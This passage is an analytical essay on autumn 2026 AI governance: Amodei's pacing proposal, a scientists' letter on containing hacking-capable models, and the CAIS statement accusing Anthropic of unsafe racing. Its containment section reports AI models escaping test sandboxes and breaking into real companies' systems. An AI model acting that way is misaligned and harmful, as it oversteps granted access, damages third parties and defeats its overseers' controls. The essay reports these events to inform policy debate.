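Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. The law he wanted would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei wanted the law to be a minimum, with states free to go further and companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agreed with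 both points but thought Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", and complained that the company was still racing towards superintelligence while asking others to be careful.

In early December the speed limit was still a proposal. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI had released new flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

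## Two letters of autumn 2026: containment standards and Anthropic's safety record

While companies and governments argued about pacing, scientists signed two letters on narrower subjects. In October 2026, several hundred of them asked for technical rules to stop AI models from breaking into other people's computers. In November, a mixed group of academics, campaigners and entrepreneurs accused Anthropic of exploiting an undeserved reputation for safety.

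### The containment letter

The letter of 13 October followed a series of break-ins during tests. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was the best known, but Meta and Google had also admitted that their models had hacked other companies, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. Anthropic had searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models broke into real companies, because a testing partner had mistakenly left its systems connected to the internet. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reported that two of the companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic.

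Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, along with computer security specialists. The published totals differ mainly because the list kept growing. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatories on the first day, the news agency dpa-AFX counted 463 from 34 countries, and InfoCom found 499 names by 19 October. Press reports do not identify who organised the letter, recruited signatories or paid for the website. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* credits Bengio as its source for the text, so he probably helped to spread it.

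The signatories made three requests:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should contain them much more securely, and should start by air-gapping them, which means cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to write standards for giving models more access safely, and to keep a record of containment failures.
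- Organisations must report security incidents that involve such failures to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

AI companies normally test models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed environment where a model can attack practice targets without touching anything else. But a sandbox is software, and a model good at finding software flaws may find one in it. An air gap removes the route out by keeping the test computers disconnected from outside networks. The signatories also wanted more research on making models behave predictably. Until that research succeeds, they argued, the limits on what a model is allowed to do should reflect how poorly researchers can predict its behaviour.

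Air-gapping a test is usually practical, but the first request also covers organisations that deploy models, and most frontier models can now find flaws in software. Taken literally, it would require companies to disconnect products that customers use to browse the web and write code. The signatories probably did not intend this, since they wanted air gaps only "initially", but they left the new body to decide where testing ends and a product begins. A rule would also need inspectors to check connections, because a written rule alone would not prevent accidents like that of Anthropic's testing partner, which had left its systems online by mistake.

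The third request has a good precedent in aviation. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney who signed, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the whole industry learns from the investigation of each air accident. He added that countries could share reports without adopting the same regulations, which makes this the easiest of the three requests for rival governments to accept. Publishing the reports "eventually" would give companies time to fix a flaw before criminals read about it.

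### The replies, and what has happened since

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. She said this on 9 October, four days before the letter came out, so she was not responding to its requests, although news reports presented her view alongside it. Within the EU, the Act's requirement to report serious incidents covers part of the letter's third request, but the Act does not create an international body.

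Yann LeCun did not sign. CNA reported his argument that the incidents mostly reflected engineering failures, not existential risks. The signatories would have agreed with much of this, since they described some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Signing did not require a belief that AI could cause human extinction. If LeCun is right, the case for their requests is arguably stronger, because engineers in other industries use standards and incident reports to reduce failures. He and the signatories disagree more about whether better engineering will be enough for future models.

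Some government actions resemble responses to the letter but came too early to have been prompted by it. In September Canada's AI minister talked with his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" to evaluate models. On 11 October the Trump administration lifted its block on American labs giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. In November California published recommendations for AI legislation that included safety and security standards (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), but nothing connects them to the letter. In early December there was still no sign of the international body, and the US administration continued to oppose binding rules.

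### The MisAnthropic statement

CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The three-sentence statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". A preamble admits that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, and says the signatories chose Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company.

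The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it "joined" a coalition. But Constantin calls CAIS the organiser in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), and the statement's website gives CAIS email addresses for enquiries. Exame (2026) noted that nobody had claimed authorship of the text.

### The charge of racing

Anthropic's own documents support this charge. Its filing with the US securities regulator described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage, according to Mint. By September Claude reportedly made more than 90% of the company's code contributions. Max Tegmark of FLI, who signed, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public and boasted to investors "in private". It is unfair to call the boasting private, since anyone can read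 the filing.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible, as Fortune (2026) reported. Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that stopping was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Six weeks is a significant delay in this industry, but Anthropic is still racing. The charge that it is doing so is accurate, though it would be just as accurate about OpenAI.

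### The revised scaling policy

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk unless it had the required safeguards, even if that meant stopping while its competitors continued. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic will consider a delay if it is ahead of its rivals and judges that its own progress would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

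Suppose Anthropic's next model needs security against theft, and the company hasn't finished building it. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to wait. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic would consider waiting if it were well ahead of OpenAI, but it could go on if the two were level. Since they are usually close, the condition for considering a delay may rarely be met.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. This is plausible, and more than a thousand lab employees later said much the same in "Pacing the Frontier". But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the promise was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold despite them.

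The company added some commitments in exchange. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. The reports help outsiders, but the promise requires little if competitors' safety efforts are weak.

So it is fair to say that Anthropic "weakened" the central pledge, but not that it did so "quietly". Anthropic published the new version with its reasons, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan discussed it with *Time* and denied it was a U-turn. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, thinks little was lost when the original was replaced. In her view, Anthropic had always concentrated on distant catastrophes and neglected the harm its chatbot could already do.

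### The charge of self-serving lobbying

CAIS says that Anthropic resisted California's SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and the AEGIS Act, and privately argued for federal rules that would override state ones. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is mixed. It never endorsed the bill but said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it publicly supported the weaker SB 53. CAIS concludes that the company supports rules it already meets and resists those that would limit its plans.

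The best evidence for this is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, which *Politico* published on 16 October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. He thought the draft might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legislative language and left out some things it wanted, in part because Amodei's ideas on pacing were so new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Both can be true, but a weak first draft from the industry's most safety-minded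 company gives other companies a reason to ask for less.

Other evidence favours Anthropic. It split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed letting government block unsafe models and perhaps impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor. These rules would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone. The essay came out 12 days after the statement, but Cimino had said in October that the company was working on how to put pacing into law, so the statement may not have prompted it.

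The third charge is therefore only partly proved. Anthropic has sometimes lobbied for weaker rules than safety advocates wanted, but it has also gone further than its rivals. "Self-serving" is a claim about motive, which cannot be settled from the record.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment and does not seem to have published a reply to each charge. After Coxon's resignation in September, a spokesperson had claimed the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and said its scaling policy set out when to slow down, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That answers Coxon better than it answers CAIS, which objects to how the policy had changed.

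### An alliance with little in common

The statement had about 90 signatories on its first day. They include people who want to stop AI development, such as three leaders of PauseAI, and people who want it to go faster, such as Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement under the name Beff Jezos. Émile Torres, a well-known critic of that movement, also signed, as did the head of the Authors Guild and a former prime minister of Nepal.

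Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, thought this alliance was possible because the text was so vague. The phrase "self-serving regulation" is a good example. CAIS objects that the rules Anthropic wants are too weak, but Verdon fears that Anthropic will use safety rules to lock out its competitors, which would require strict rules. The two sides would oppose each other on almost any actual bill.

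About a quarter of the first signatories have done technical work on AI, including Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI. Roughly a dozen are mathematicians, three of whom have won the Fields Medal. Members of the public can also sign on the website.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who had signed the containment letter five weeks earlier, are not on the statement's list of launch signatories. They don't appear to have explained why, and they may have disagreed, been busy or never been asked. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded, did sign. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, said he stayed out because he found the statement "too strong for my taste", although he believes Anthropic seeks power.

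Dan Hendrycks of CAIS claimed that "numerous" AI safety groups agreed in private but could not sign without risking relationships or funding. That fear is plausible, because many safety researchers work with Anthropic or hope to. But he named no group, and an organiser has an interest in saying that more groups support a letter than signed it.

### The share sale

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, 17% above the sale price, according to Business Today, which valued the company at about $1.8 trillion, including shares not yet issued. These figures don't show that investors read the statement, let alone rejected it. The statement did not ask them to do anything specific. An investor could even have bought shares because they believed its first charge, since a company that automates its own research might make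 a great deal of money.

### What naming a company does to credibility

The October signatories asked readers to trust them on subjects they knew well, such as what a model can do and how to contain it. The November charges mostly concern a published policy and a lobbying record, which anyone can look up and which a Fields Medal does not qualify someone to judge. A few signatories do have relevant expertise, such as the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and Oliver Hart, who won his Nobel prize for work on contracts and so knows why promises are hard to enforce. Readers can learn more about the charges by checking them than by counting the other signatories.

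Because the statement accuses one company, its signatories' ties to that company's rivals also matter. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Hendrycks was advising xAI in 2024, but the signatory list gives only his post at CAIS, and the statement's title is an insult Elon Musk often uses for Anthropic. However, an early investor in Anthropic was behind CAIS's main early funder, and Hendrycks's signature hardly served that donor's interests. These ties don't make the charges false, and the first two charges largely hold up, but Anthropic's defenders can easily point to the ties instead of discussing the charges.

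The choice of target is also open to question, since OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the month before and nobody organised a statement against it. If a company that makes safety promises gets more criticism for weakening them than its rivals get for making few, other companies may decide to promise nothing. In *Anthropic delenda est*, PauseAI US director Elmore answers that Anthropic does a harm the others don't, by persuading people that superintelligence can be built safely. Nate Soares of MIRI, who signed, is less sure that building it is always wrong. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he argues that a company which takes on that responsibility must also do everything it can to end the race. This standard is more demanding than keeping a policy unchanged, and fairer to apply to a company that says it is racing reluctantly.

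CAIS has probably made its own work harder in one respect. In 2023 it persuaded Amodei to sign a one-sentence statement that his critics could also accept, but lab employees may now hesitate to sign the next one. On the other hand, an organiser that never criticised a signatory's company would deserve less trust as a watchdog. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The 2017 experiment on climate scientists is little help, because its readers never saw a scientist accuse a company by name.
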